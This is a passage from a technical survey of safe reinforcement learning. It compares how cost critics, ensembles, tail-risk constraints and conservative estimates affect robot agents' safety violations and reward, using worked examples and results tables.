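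Old failures can also become misleading, because they reflect the actions of earlier policies. If a better policy could recover from a stumble that used to end in a fall, the critic overestimates the risk. If the critic then vetoes the actions that lead to the stumble, the new policy never generates the recoveries that would correct the estimate. Ju and colleagues give less weight to unsafe examples in which the failure came later, because those labels are less reliable. This should reduce the problem, since a fall one step after a stumble depends much less on the policy than a fall 20 steps after it.

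Methods that protect a network's parameters instead of its data face a similar trade-off. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared agents whose tasks changed over time. Three constrained methods, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, had lower costs than ordinary PPO and the methods designed to prevent forgetting, but they forgot more. Experience replay and elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced forgetting but led to higher costs. Combining elastic weight consolidation with a safety objective gave the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tasks, but reduced reward somewhat. The forgetting score measures the whole agent, so the study does not show whether its cost critics forgot particular dangers.

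Researchers have also begun to store a language model's own failures. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a second model to flag unsafe text in the language model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. When the second model flags two consecutive positions, the unsafe beginning of the reasoning goes into a replay buffer, and the language model later trains on recovering from it. The buffer changes with the language model's failures, but it can contain only those that the second model detects.

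Evidence about danger can come from outside the agent's experience. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave an agent a few stored image sequences that showed the approach to a fatal state. A memory network compares the agent's recent observations with these examples and produces a penalty when they are similar. In a simulated street, the agent learned to avoid the fatal state without having to enter it first. But at some settings of the penalty threshold, the agent's avoidance became so broad that Sanchez and colleagues compare it to an anxiety disorder.

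## Ensembles and quantiles that raise the estimate where it is uncertain

A margin added to guard against low cost estimates should be large for routes the delivery robot has hardly tried and close to zero for routes it has taken many times. Adding 0.02 to every estimate would rule out every route. The estimate for the corridor would rise from 0.001 to 0.021, over twice the limit, even if the robot had made thousands of trips there and the original estimate was correct. Varying the margin requires a measure of the critic's uncertainty, which a single network does not provide.

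### The upper confidence bound

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use their disagreement as the measure. If $E$ critics give the estimates $\hat Q_C^i$, with average $\bar Q_C$, the raised estimate is

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar Q_C(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\bigl(\hat Q_C^i(s,a) - \bar Q_C(s,a)\bigr)^2}.$$

The ensemble's cost estimate is the average of its critics' estimates plus $k$ standard deviations, an approximate upper confidence bound (UCB) on the true cost. The critics have the same architecture and train on the same data, differing only in their random initial weights. Training should bring their estimates together where the data determine the answer, but their initial differences should persist where data are scarce.

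The policy update and the update of $\lambda$ both use the raised estimate, but the critics' training targets do not. Each critic bootstraps from a delayed copy of itself, without the margin. A margin inside the target would accumulate from state to state, as the minimisation bias does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a margin of 0.05 at every backup would grow to about 5.

The initial overestimate for the hopping robot shrank during training, as the spread between the critics fell towards zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the policy near one solution, so new data accumulate where they are needed to train the critics.

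### Effects on cost and reward

The full algorithm, CAL, uses four critics for walking and running robots and six for navigation. Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 on every task except one, where they used 0.8. They compared CAL with three off-policy methods over six random seeds: SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier, WCSAC, and CVPO. CVPO first computes an intermediate policy within the cost limit, then trains the agent's policy to match it. With limited data, CAL outperformed all three on every task. It also reached about the same reward as the best of five on-policy methods, which had 5 million steps of experience and needed many more samples than CAL. One on-policy method earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks, but none of the five met the cost limit on all tasks.

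On most tasks, CAL made 20 training updates per step of experience, far more than the baselines, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its margin. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the baselines more updates on two tasks. The baselines earned more reward but satisfied the constraint no better, so the number of updates does not explain CAL's lower cost.

A larger $k$ generally reduced cost in training and testing, but too large a value limited reward. The right value is hard to choose because the margin also depends on how much the critics disagree, which changes during training. With $k = 0.5$ and the augmented Lagrangian, CAL violated the limit less than a version with a much larger $k$ and no augmented Lagrangian. The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics usually lowered cost, but the benefit was clearer on a difficult car-navigation task than on two simpler ones.

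The best settings also depend on the cost signal. In Wu and colleagues' walking and running tasks, the cost at each step was the robot's speed, so every step was informative. When Li and colleagues used all-or-nothing speed costs, many updates per step quickly made CAL too cautious, so they reduced the number to one.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL generated 2.4 times the payments of the next-best method. Its violation rate was the lowest of the five methods but still 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others.

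*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound to an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and so cannot collect new data to resolve the critics' disagreements. The agent stayed within the cost limit on four speed-limit tasks. But the method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and trains the critics to overestimate cost, and the main experiments do not separate the effects of these three measures.

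### Randomness in the outcome

Disagreement between critics reflects uncertainty about the estimate, called epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. The randomness of the outcome itself, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data is collected. A robot that knows the short cut's fall probability is exactly 0.05 still cannot tell whether it will fall on the next trip.

A limit on average cost does not account for this randomness. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The conditional value at risk, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For this policy, $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$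 is 100.

WCSAC, the method of Yang and colleagues, applies the cost limit to this tail average. In the version that *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes, the critic predicts the mean $Q_C$ and the variance $V_C$ of the total cost and treats its distribution as normal. The tail average is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_C + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V_C},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The example policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63 instead of 100. Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, acknowledge that the normal approximation may underestimate cost, and they offer quantile regression as a more conservative alternative.

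A quantile critic outputs $M$ values that together describe the distribution of total cost. Output $m$ estimates the cost that a fraction $(m-0.5)/M$ of outcomes do not exceed. To learn the 90th percentile, training penalises an observed cost above the prediction nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the prediction settles where about one outcome in ten is higher. The average of the highest outputs estimates the CVaR without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

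When the only cost is a single failure with probability $p \le \alpha$, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ equals $p/\alpha$. If the robot's owner applied the limit of 0.01 to $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$, the robot could fall on at most 0.1% of trips and would have to stay in the corridor. A tail constraint on a single failure is therefore just a stricter limit on the average, but it becomes a different kind of constraint when some failures have higher costs than others.

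A tail constraint also tolerates some error in the critic. If the critic estimates the chance of a fall on the short cut at 0.02 instead of 0.05, its estimate of $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 0.2, still far above the limit. But a critic that predicts no falls also predicts a tail average of zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies this dependence on the critic's estimate as a weakness of WCSAC early in training, because an underestimated tail also keeps $\lambda$ too low.

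### Optimistic exploration

Caution can also prevent an agent from discovering a safe route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path costs 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard is present and 2 otherwise. The long path always costs 4. The short path's average cost of 4.7 is within the limit of 5, but its cost in the worst 5% of episodes exceeds it. An agent that constrains the cost of those worst episodes should therefore take the long path.

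WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues argue that it failed because it overestimated the long path's cost, which kept the agent from exploring that path.

Their algorithm, ORAC, uses an ensemble of quantile critics and reverses the sign of the margin while the agent collects data. It subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from the cost estimate, adds a multiple of it to the reward estimate, and shifts the agent's actions toward those that score better under these optimistic estimates. ORAC still trains the policy itself on the cautious tail estimate. It found the long path in every run with the guard at 15% and in 80% of runs with the guard at 10%.

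ORAC's advantage was smaller on harder tasks. On a navigation task with a limit of 10 on $\text{CVaR}_{0.5}$, ORAC met the limit at 9.6 and WCSAC exceeded it at 11.9, with almost equal rewards. With the limit on $\text{CVaR}_{0.25}$, the average reward was 11.2 for ORAC and 10.1 for WCSAC. McCarthy and colleagues describe ORAC's reward as significantly higher, but the standard deviations were more than 3 over ten seeds. In a simulation of a building's energy supply, both methods kept the worst 5% of episodes within the limit, and ORAC earned more reward. McCarthy and colleagues note that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safety during training.

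Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC to test whether such critics limit the cost of the worst episodes. Their version has three quantile cost critics, penalises the average of the highest quarter of predicted costs, and uses a fixed $\lambda$. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost of the worst ten with a limit of 25. On three speed-limit tasks, every run stayed within the limit, as did four of five runs on a fourth. On four navigation tasks, no method did. On one of these, the adapted ORAC had an average cost of 20 over all episodes but 204 over the worst tenth.

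The tail critic may not be the reason for the successes. On two of the speed-limit tasks, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail average with the ordinary average of the predicted costs, and every run still met the standard. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when safe, high-reward episodes are common. On a navigation task where such episodes were rare, stronger penalties on cost reduced the reward almost to zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130.

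### Truncated quantile critics

Li and colleagues' COX-Q also trains several quantile critics, but it pools their outputs. For cost, it drops the lowest few pooled values and averages the rest. For reward, it drops the highest values instead. Dropping more values makes both estimates more pessimistic, and pooling makes the gradients less noisy.

Dropping the lowest values does little when harm is rare, because most of the values are already zero. Suppose five critics with 25 outputs each give the short cut an average cost of 0.028. Dropping five zeros from the 125 values raises the average by 4%, to about 0.029. The critics may also miss very rare failures entirely. The highest of 25 outputs estimates the 98th percentile, which is zero if failures happen less than 2% of the time, so a critic trained perfectly with the plain quantile loss would put the corridor's cost at zero. The smoothed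 loss common in practice makes this cut-off less sharp.

Li and colleagues dropped low cost values only on speed-limit tasks. They found that dropping too many values could hold back learning on navigation tasks, where signals are sparse. On those tasks they kept the whole pool and gave the policy and $\lambda$ an upper bound on the tail average. The cost bias converged to zero on the navigation tasks, which is evidence for pooling and tail estimates but not for dropping low values.

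COX-Q also limits how far exploration may shift an action. Let $r$ be the cost limit minus the predicted cost, and $s$ the rate at which the predicted cost rises in the direction of the shift. When both are positive, the maximum shift is $r/s$. If the critics estimate $s$ at half its true value, this maximum is twice what it should be. Underestimating the present cost also raises it, by increasing $r$. Li and colleagues state that without accurate estimates the method does not effectively control the cost of exploration, especially early in training. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q reduces the maximum shift when recent measured costs exceed the cost limit.

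On four speed-limit tasks, with ten seeds each, COX-Q's test cost was soon almost zero, and its training cost stayed near or below the limit for most of the run. (The main text gives this limit as 5 and the appendix as 25.) The other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one task. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that most of the gain in reward came from the pooled critics and most of the control over training cost came from the exploration rule.

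On five navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the reward of the other off-policy methods, with a clear lead on three. The exploration rule made little difference on the navigation tasks. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions in fewer than 10% of early steps, and the critics' early underestimates weakened the rule when it did apply.

Li and colleagues also trained driving agents in three scenarios, with one seed each, and ran 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Each collision had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. For this comparison they rebuilt ORAC with pooled critics. The table gives totals over the three scenarios.

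| Method | Collisions in testing | Episodes that timed out | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC with pooled critics | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL but 16% more unsafe events in training. ORAC's optimism led to high costs while it gathered data, and its final policy often failed to finish the overtaking task in time. No method came close to the cost limit. Even COX-Q's best result, 14 unsafe events in 2,000 episodes at the intersection, gives an average cost of 0.07, seven times the limit. Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that the constraint would always be active.

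### Taking the highest estimate

An agent can also use the highest estimate in the ensemble. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this after training, with the networks fixed. If the ensemble's highest cost estimate for a candidate action exceeds the episode's remaining cost budget by $x$, the shield multiplies that action's weight by $e^{-x}$. The agent then samples from the reweighted candidates.

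The strength of this shield depends on the units of cost. An action that exceeds the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight. If the delivery robot had a remaining budget of 0.01 and the short cut had a predicted cost of 0.05, the short cut would keep 96% of its weight. A designer would have to rescale the cost for the shield to have much effect on a rare failure.

The paper tested the shield on five tasks that differed from those in training. For a simulated four-legged robot, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the reward from 248 to 324. For a running robot, it reduced the cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the reward fell from 253 to 154. When the paper varied the budget, violations occurred mostly at budgets near zero, where even a small error in the critics matters. The comparison covers the whole shield, so it does not show how much using the highest estimate contributed.

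### When the critics share an error

Disagreement among the critics reveals an error only if they do not all share it. Suppose five critics estimate the short cut's fall probability as 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. Their average is 0.028 and their standard deviation is 0.0075, so with $k = 2$ the raised estimate is 0.043, still below the true value of 0.05. The next table shows where the robot settles if $\lambda$ is also updated using the estimate and the critics' estimates for the corridor are correct.

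| Estimate used | Value for the short cut | Trips by the short cut | True falls per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.028 | 33% | 0.0173 |
| Average plus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.032 | 29% | 0.0153 |
| Highest of the five | 0.040 | 23% | 0.0123 |
| Average plus 2 standard deviations | 0.043 | 21% | 0.0115 |
| Average plus 3 standard deviations | 0.050 | 18% | 0.0099 |

Every margin reduces the number of falls, but only the largest brings the robot within the limit of 0.01. The designer cannot know in advance that $k$ has to be about 3, because the spread between the five critics does not measure an error they all share.

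A simple model shows how quickly the required $k$ grows. Let each critic's error have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two critics. The average of $E$ critics then has an error with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{E}},$$

while the typical (root-mean-square) spread between the critics is

$$\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{E}\Bigr)}.$$

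When the critics' errors are correlated, the average has a larger error, and the spread, which is meant to indicate that error, is smaller. The next table gives the $k$ at which the margin, for this typical spread, equals two standard deviations of the average's error.

| Correlation between errors | Five critics | Very many critics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
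| 0.99 | 22 | 20 |

The usual setting of $k = 0.5$ gives a margin of about one standard deviation when the critics' errors are independent, but only about a seventh of a standard deviation when their correlation is 0.9. Adding critics hardly helps in the second case, which may be one reason CAL was not very sensitive to its ensemble size.

The correlation between the critics' errors also determines how much an ensemble reduces the minimisation bias. When a policy chooses between two actions with the same true cost by taking the one with the lower estimated cost, a single critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by $0.56\sigma$ on average. Averaging five critics with independent errors reduces this bias to $0.25\sigma$, even without a margin. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias is still $0.54\sigma$, because the policy can exploit the errors the critics share.

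Cost critics are likely to share errors because they usually train on the same data. Suppose each of five critics is a table with a separate entry for each route, and all five train on the same 200 trips over the short cut. After training, they all give the same estimate for that route, which is the fraction of those trips that ended in a fall. The critics agree exactly, even though that fraction has a standard deviation of 0.015. Disagreement between networks with different initial weights can therefore show where they lack data, but not whether the data happened to contain too few falls.

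The published measurements contain signs that the critics in an ensemble share an error. On the sparse-cost navigation task, CAL raised its estimate by half a standard deviation, and the raised estimate was still not too high, even early in training. The average of its critics must therefore have been too low by at least that margin. Li and colleagues also measured early underestimates, in agents with five cost critics each. Neither study reports the correlation between the critics' errors. Researchers could measure it by freezing the policy, running many episodes from the same states and counting how often the critics err on the same side of the measured cost.

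Giving each critic its own data would make the errors more independent. If the 200 trips were split evenly among the five tables, 40 to each, their average would be as accurate as before, and the typical spread would be 0.031, twice the standard deviation of that average. A margin with $k = 1$ would then work as intended. However, each critic's data would include only two falls on average, with a 13% chance of including none. This doesn't make the tables' average less accurate, but a neural network has to learn from its examples which states are dangerous, and two falls may be too few for that.

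Separate training targets also help preserve differences between critics. Each critic in CAL has its own target, so one critic's error does not enter another's target. Li and colleagues warn that pooling in COX-Q gives all the critics highly correlated gradients and may suppress their diversity on unfamiliar states and actions. They suggest random priors as one possible remedy, which add a fixed random function to each network's output. The network learns to cancel this function where it has data, but elsewhere the random functions keep the critics' estimates different.

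None of these remedies reveals a danger on a familiar route if the danger has not yet appeared in the data. After 200 trips down the corridor without a fall, critics with separate data, separate targets or random priors would all learn a cost near zero. Their estimates would differ little, so the margin would be close to zero whether the true fall probability was 0.001 or 0.01.

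## Critics trained to overestimate danger, and what that costs

Some methods train a single critic to overestimate cost instead of relying on disagreement within an ensemble. The designer still has to choose which actions the critic should rate as more dangerous than the data indicate.

### Raising the estimate for the current policy's actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets that keeps reward estimates low for actions the data do not cover. With the sign reversed, the same method keeps cost estimates high. Their critic minimises

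$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\bigl[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\bigr],$$

averaged over the states in the replay buffer. Here $\mu$ is the mix of actions that the buffer records in a state, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The squared term fits the critic to the data. The bracket pushes predicted cost down on recorded actions and up on the actions that the current policy would take, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this push.

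The critic also filters actions before the agent executes them. The algorithm draws a new action whenever the predicted failure probability exceeds

$$(1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat J_C),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 0.03, this threshold is never above 0.0003, and it is negative whenever recent failures exceed the limit. No probability can meet a negative threshold. The algorithm then falls back on the lowest estimate among 100 candidates, so only the ranking of the actions matters, and an equal increase for all of them changes nothing.

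Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with four random seeds each. In two tasks, a point robot and a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot that started with a controller that could already stand had to walk without falling. The method reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. Two of those earlier methods, CPO and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks, also came close to zero failures, but much later.

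A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower gains in reward. Quite a few failures remained even at a limit of zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Before training on the car task, they added 1,000 examples of states labeled by hand as safe or unsafe to the buffer, and failures fell significantly.

The experiments are less informative about how much the pessimism contributed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance each time. If the overestimation had been the main source of safety, a hundredfold change in its strength should have made a visible difference. Most of the safety may have come from the filter, since it often depends on the ranking alone.

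### When the increase cancels, and when nothing limits it

The loss has some consequences that Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not work through. For a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The estimate goes up for actions that the current policy takes more often than they appear in the buffer, and down for actions that it takes less often. The average change over the current policy's actions is never negative, but the change can be negative for a particular action. The table shows the changes for the delivery robot with $\alpha = 0.01$.

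| Short cuts in the buffer | Short cuts under the policy | Change for the short cut | Change for the corridor | Average over the policy's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | +0.006 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.009 | +0.080 | +0.071 |

In the last row, the robot has learned that the short cut is dangerous and now mostly uses the corridor, but the buffer still consists mainly of short cuts. If the targets are correct, the critic estimates 0.081 for the corridor and 0.041 for the short cut. The safe route looks about twice as dangerous as the risky one, which pushes the robot back towards its old behaviour. This pull towards recorded actions is the purpose of the method when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but during online training it also hinders changes that make the policy safer.

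The pessimism disappears in the middle row. If the buffer holds only unfiltered data from the current policy, $\pi$ equals $\mu$ and the two terms in the bracket cancel, leaving an ordinary critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues keep each new policy close to the last one, so with a buffer of only the latest unfiltered data, the average increase would be at most about $0.02\alpha$ per backup. Bootstrapping can add up these increases over many steps while the policy is changing, but they vanish as it converges. Their safety guarantee has the same weakness, because the $\alpha$ it requires grows without bound as successive policies become more similar. Their algorithm keeps older data in its buffer, which preserves some of the pessimism for longer.

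Filtering creates a different problem. Suppose the policy proposes the short cut on 20% of trips and the filter rejects it every time, so the buffer contains only corridor trips. The loss still raises the estimate for the short cut, because the policy proposes it. The buffer has no short-cut trips to offset this increase, so the estimate climbs to the cap of 1. The estimate for the corridor falls by $0.2\alpha$, because the robot takes the corridor more often than the policy proposes it. The critic therefore overestimates the danger of the short cut, which the filter already rejects, and underestimates the danger of the corridor, which the robot takes.

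The overestimate also spreads to earlier states, because the bootstrapped target averages over every action the policy proposes, including those the filter would stop. With estimates of 1 for the short cut and 0 for the corridor, the state before the fork gets a predicted risk of 0.2, while the filtered robot's true risk there is 0.001.

Training stops raising the critic's estimate once the policy no longer proposes the short cut, but the estimate stays high because rejected actions receive no labels. If the critic is a neural network, evidence from similar actions that pass the filter can weaken these effects.

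### Adding cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues direct the pessimism at places where the agent has already caused harm. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states, meaning states with a recorded cost above zero. It compresses each state to a shorter list of numbers and measures the distances $\ell_i$ from the agent's present state to the ten nearest states in memory. The added cost, which they call intrinsic cost, is

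$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

before normalisation. A stored state at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 9% as much to the sum as one at distance zero, so the warning fades quickly away from the danger. The critic's target becomes $c + \beta c^I + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the added cost.

To prevent too much pessimism, Gao and colleagues compare the critic's estimate with the discounted cost they measure along the current policy's trajectories. If $e_n$ is the estimate minus the measured cost at update $n$, and $\eta$ is the critic's step size, the next weight is

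$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Bigl\{0,\;\gamma^n\Bigl(\beta_n - \frac{\eta\, e_n}{c^I}\Bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

An underestimate raises $\beta$ and an overestimate lowers it, apart from the factor $\gamma^n$.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to PID-Lagrangian and trained on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE violated the limit much less during training than the methods it extended, and earned similar or higher rewards. On the speed-limit tasks it stayed within the limit throughout. They also tried the cost version of TD3's remedy, which takes the higher of two critics' estimates. On two navigation tasks this reduced the underestimation of cost but did not remove it, and MICE's estimates were closer to the measured cost.

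In a further test, replacing the intrinsic cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward in every case, and the agent violated the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Raising the estimate further therefore does not reliably make an agent safer. A constant makes safe and unsafe actions look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't help the policy distinguish between them.

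The memory contains the unsafe states that the policy visited in the previous iteration. Gao and colleagues chose recent states so that the warnings would match the current policy, and they limit the size of each policy update for the same reason. But once the policy has become safe, it stops adding unsafe states to the memory. An iteration of 200 trips down the corridor usually contains no fall, which leaves the memory empty and the intrinsic cost at zero everywhere, including on the short cut. The warning then remains only in the critic's parameters, where the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed can erase it.

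The navigation tasks do not test this case, because an agent that uses up its allowance of 25 keeps recording unsafe states. Gao and colleagues ran one navigation task with a limit of zero and report that MICE complied. They suggest building the memory from an existing dataset when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect. Such a memory could still contain unsafe states after the agent stopped failing, although some might no longer be relevant to the new policy.

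When harm is rare, measured costs also don't reliably show whether the critic overestimates danger. After 200 trips without a fall, the measured cost is zero, so even a correct estimate of 0.001 counts as an overestimate and lowers $\beta$. The factor $\gamma^n$ also shrinks the weight over time, regardless of the errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so a large underestimate found then would hardly raise $\beta$.

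Gao and colleagues include the factor so they can prove that the critic converges to the true cost. The proof therefore covers a critic that no longer overestimates danger. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which a safe agent must not do.

### The reward lost to excessive caution

Suppose a critic adds the same margin $m$ to the estimates for both of the robot's routes, and the algorithm updates $\lambda$ from the estimated cost. The robot then takes the short cut on a fraction $(0.009-m)/0.049$ of trips. A margin of 0.005 reduces this from 18% to 8% and lowers the average reward from 1.184 to 1.082. At a margin of 0.009, the robot never takes the short cut.

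With any larger margin, $\lambda$ rises indefinitely. Once it reaches 1,000, a difference of 0.001 in predicted cost counts as much as a reward of 1, so small errors in the cost critic influence the policy more than the task reward does.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of several ways a conservative critic can stall learning. The critic may also give high values to large regions, which blurs the boundary between dangerous states and unfamiliar but safe ones. When $\lambda$ is high, the critic may mark nearly every action as unsafe. The policy needs the slope of the predicted cost to find safer actions, and that slope disappears when all predictions are near the maximum. If the critic produces its probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, the slope at a prediction of 0.99 is only 4% of its greatest value.

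*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measures how reward falls as caution increases. The agent learns from a fixed dataset. A generative model produces additional state-action pairs, some unsafe and others unlike anything in the data. Training pushes the average predicted cost of these pairs above one threshold and their predicted reward below another.

Tao and colleagues score each recorded action by the worst cost that follows it, discounted by 5% per step, and count the action as unsafe if its score is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, an action is unsafe if harm follows within about 14 steps. A lower cut-off also includes actions taken longer before the harm. The table shows reward on a normalised scale and cost as a multiple of the limit, so costs below 1 are acceptable.

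| Cut-off for an unsafe action | Car driving in a circle: reward / cost | Point robot navigating: reward / cost | Ant robot with a speed limit: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

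On the car task, adding some caution by lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.75 brought the cost within the limit and took away only 3% of the reward. At a cut-off of 0.5, all three agents were already well within the limit. Lowering it further took away the ant robot's entire reward and only reduced its cost from 7% of the limit to zero. Part of the lost reward may come from pessimism about reward rather than about cost, since the method applies both to the same actions.

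An agent that learns online may also leave safe regions unexplored. As a rough sign of this, if its measured cost stays far below the cost limit while $\lambda$ remains high, the critic is probably overestimating the danger somewhere.

### Concentrating pessimism where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues' Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) varies the strength of the pessimism from one training example to the next. For each example, it computes the gradient $g$ of the predicted cost with respect to the network's parameters, and compares it with the gradients $g_i$ of all the examples in the batch:

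$$u = g^\top\Bigl(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Bigr)^{-1} g .$$

The small term $\delta I$ makes the matrix invertible. The score $u$ is close to 1 for an example that resembles no other in the batch, and close to 0.02 for one that appears 50 times. The weight on the pessimistic part of the loss is $\log(1+u)$, so it is about 0.69 for the unique example and 0.02 for the repeated one. USC doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

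The pessimistic part compares the recorded action with actions drawn uniformly at random, and Bethell and colleagues describe it as raising the predicted cost of the random actions. These usually differ from the recorded action even after the policy has settled, so this avoids the cancellation in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss. However, the printed formula has the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower the predicted cost of the random actions. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the published code.

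A second step, called refinement, selects the most uncertain examples in the buffer and gives each an artificial cost target. USC interpolates this target from the nearest examples on which the critic is confident, and limits how far the critic can move towards it. This should make the critic's cost estimates smoother and more detailed. But if those nearest examples are all safe, an unfamiliar danger among them receives a low target. The doubled weight also misses dangers that the critic underestimates, because it depends on the predicted cost.

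The conference version, *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), compares USC with a plain safety critic and a conservative one on six tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Plain critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, easier | 1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder | 5 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
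| Car to button, easier | 5 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car to button, harder | 5 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching | 5 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues summarise the results as about 40% fewer safety violations and about 83% less error in the cost gradient. The 40% figure matches the two button tasks, where USC's cost was 37% and 39% below that of an unconstrained agent. USC had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks, but the differences on the four car tasks were small. USC's average cost was above the limit on four of the six tasks.

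The figure of 83% comes from the harder goal task. Bethell and colleagues calculated the mean squared error of the slopes in each critic's map of predicted cost, relative to the true map. The error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for USC. Adding the same amount everywhere would leave every slope unchanged, so the conservative critic must have distorted the map as well as raised it. The conservative critic had the lowest error on another measure, the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04, compared with 0.08 for USC and 0.09 for the plain critic. A critic can therefore separate safe areas from unsafe ones well and still have slopes that guide the policy poorly between them.

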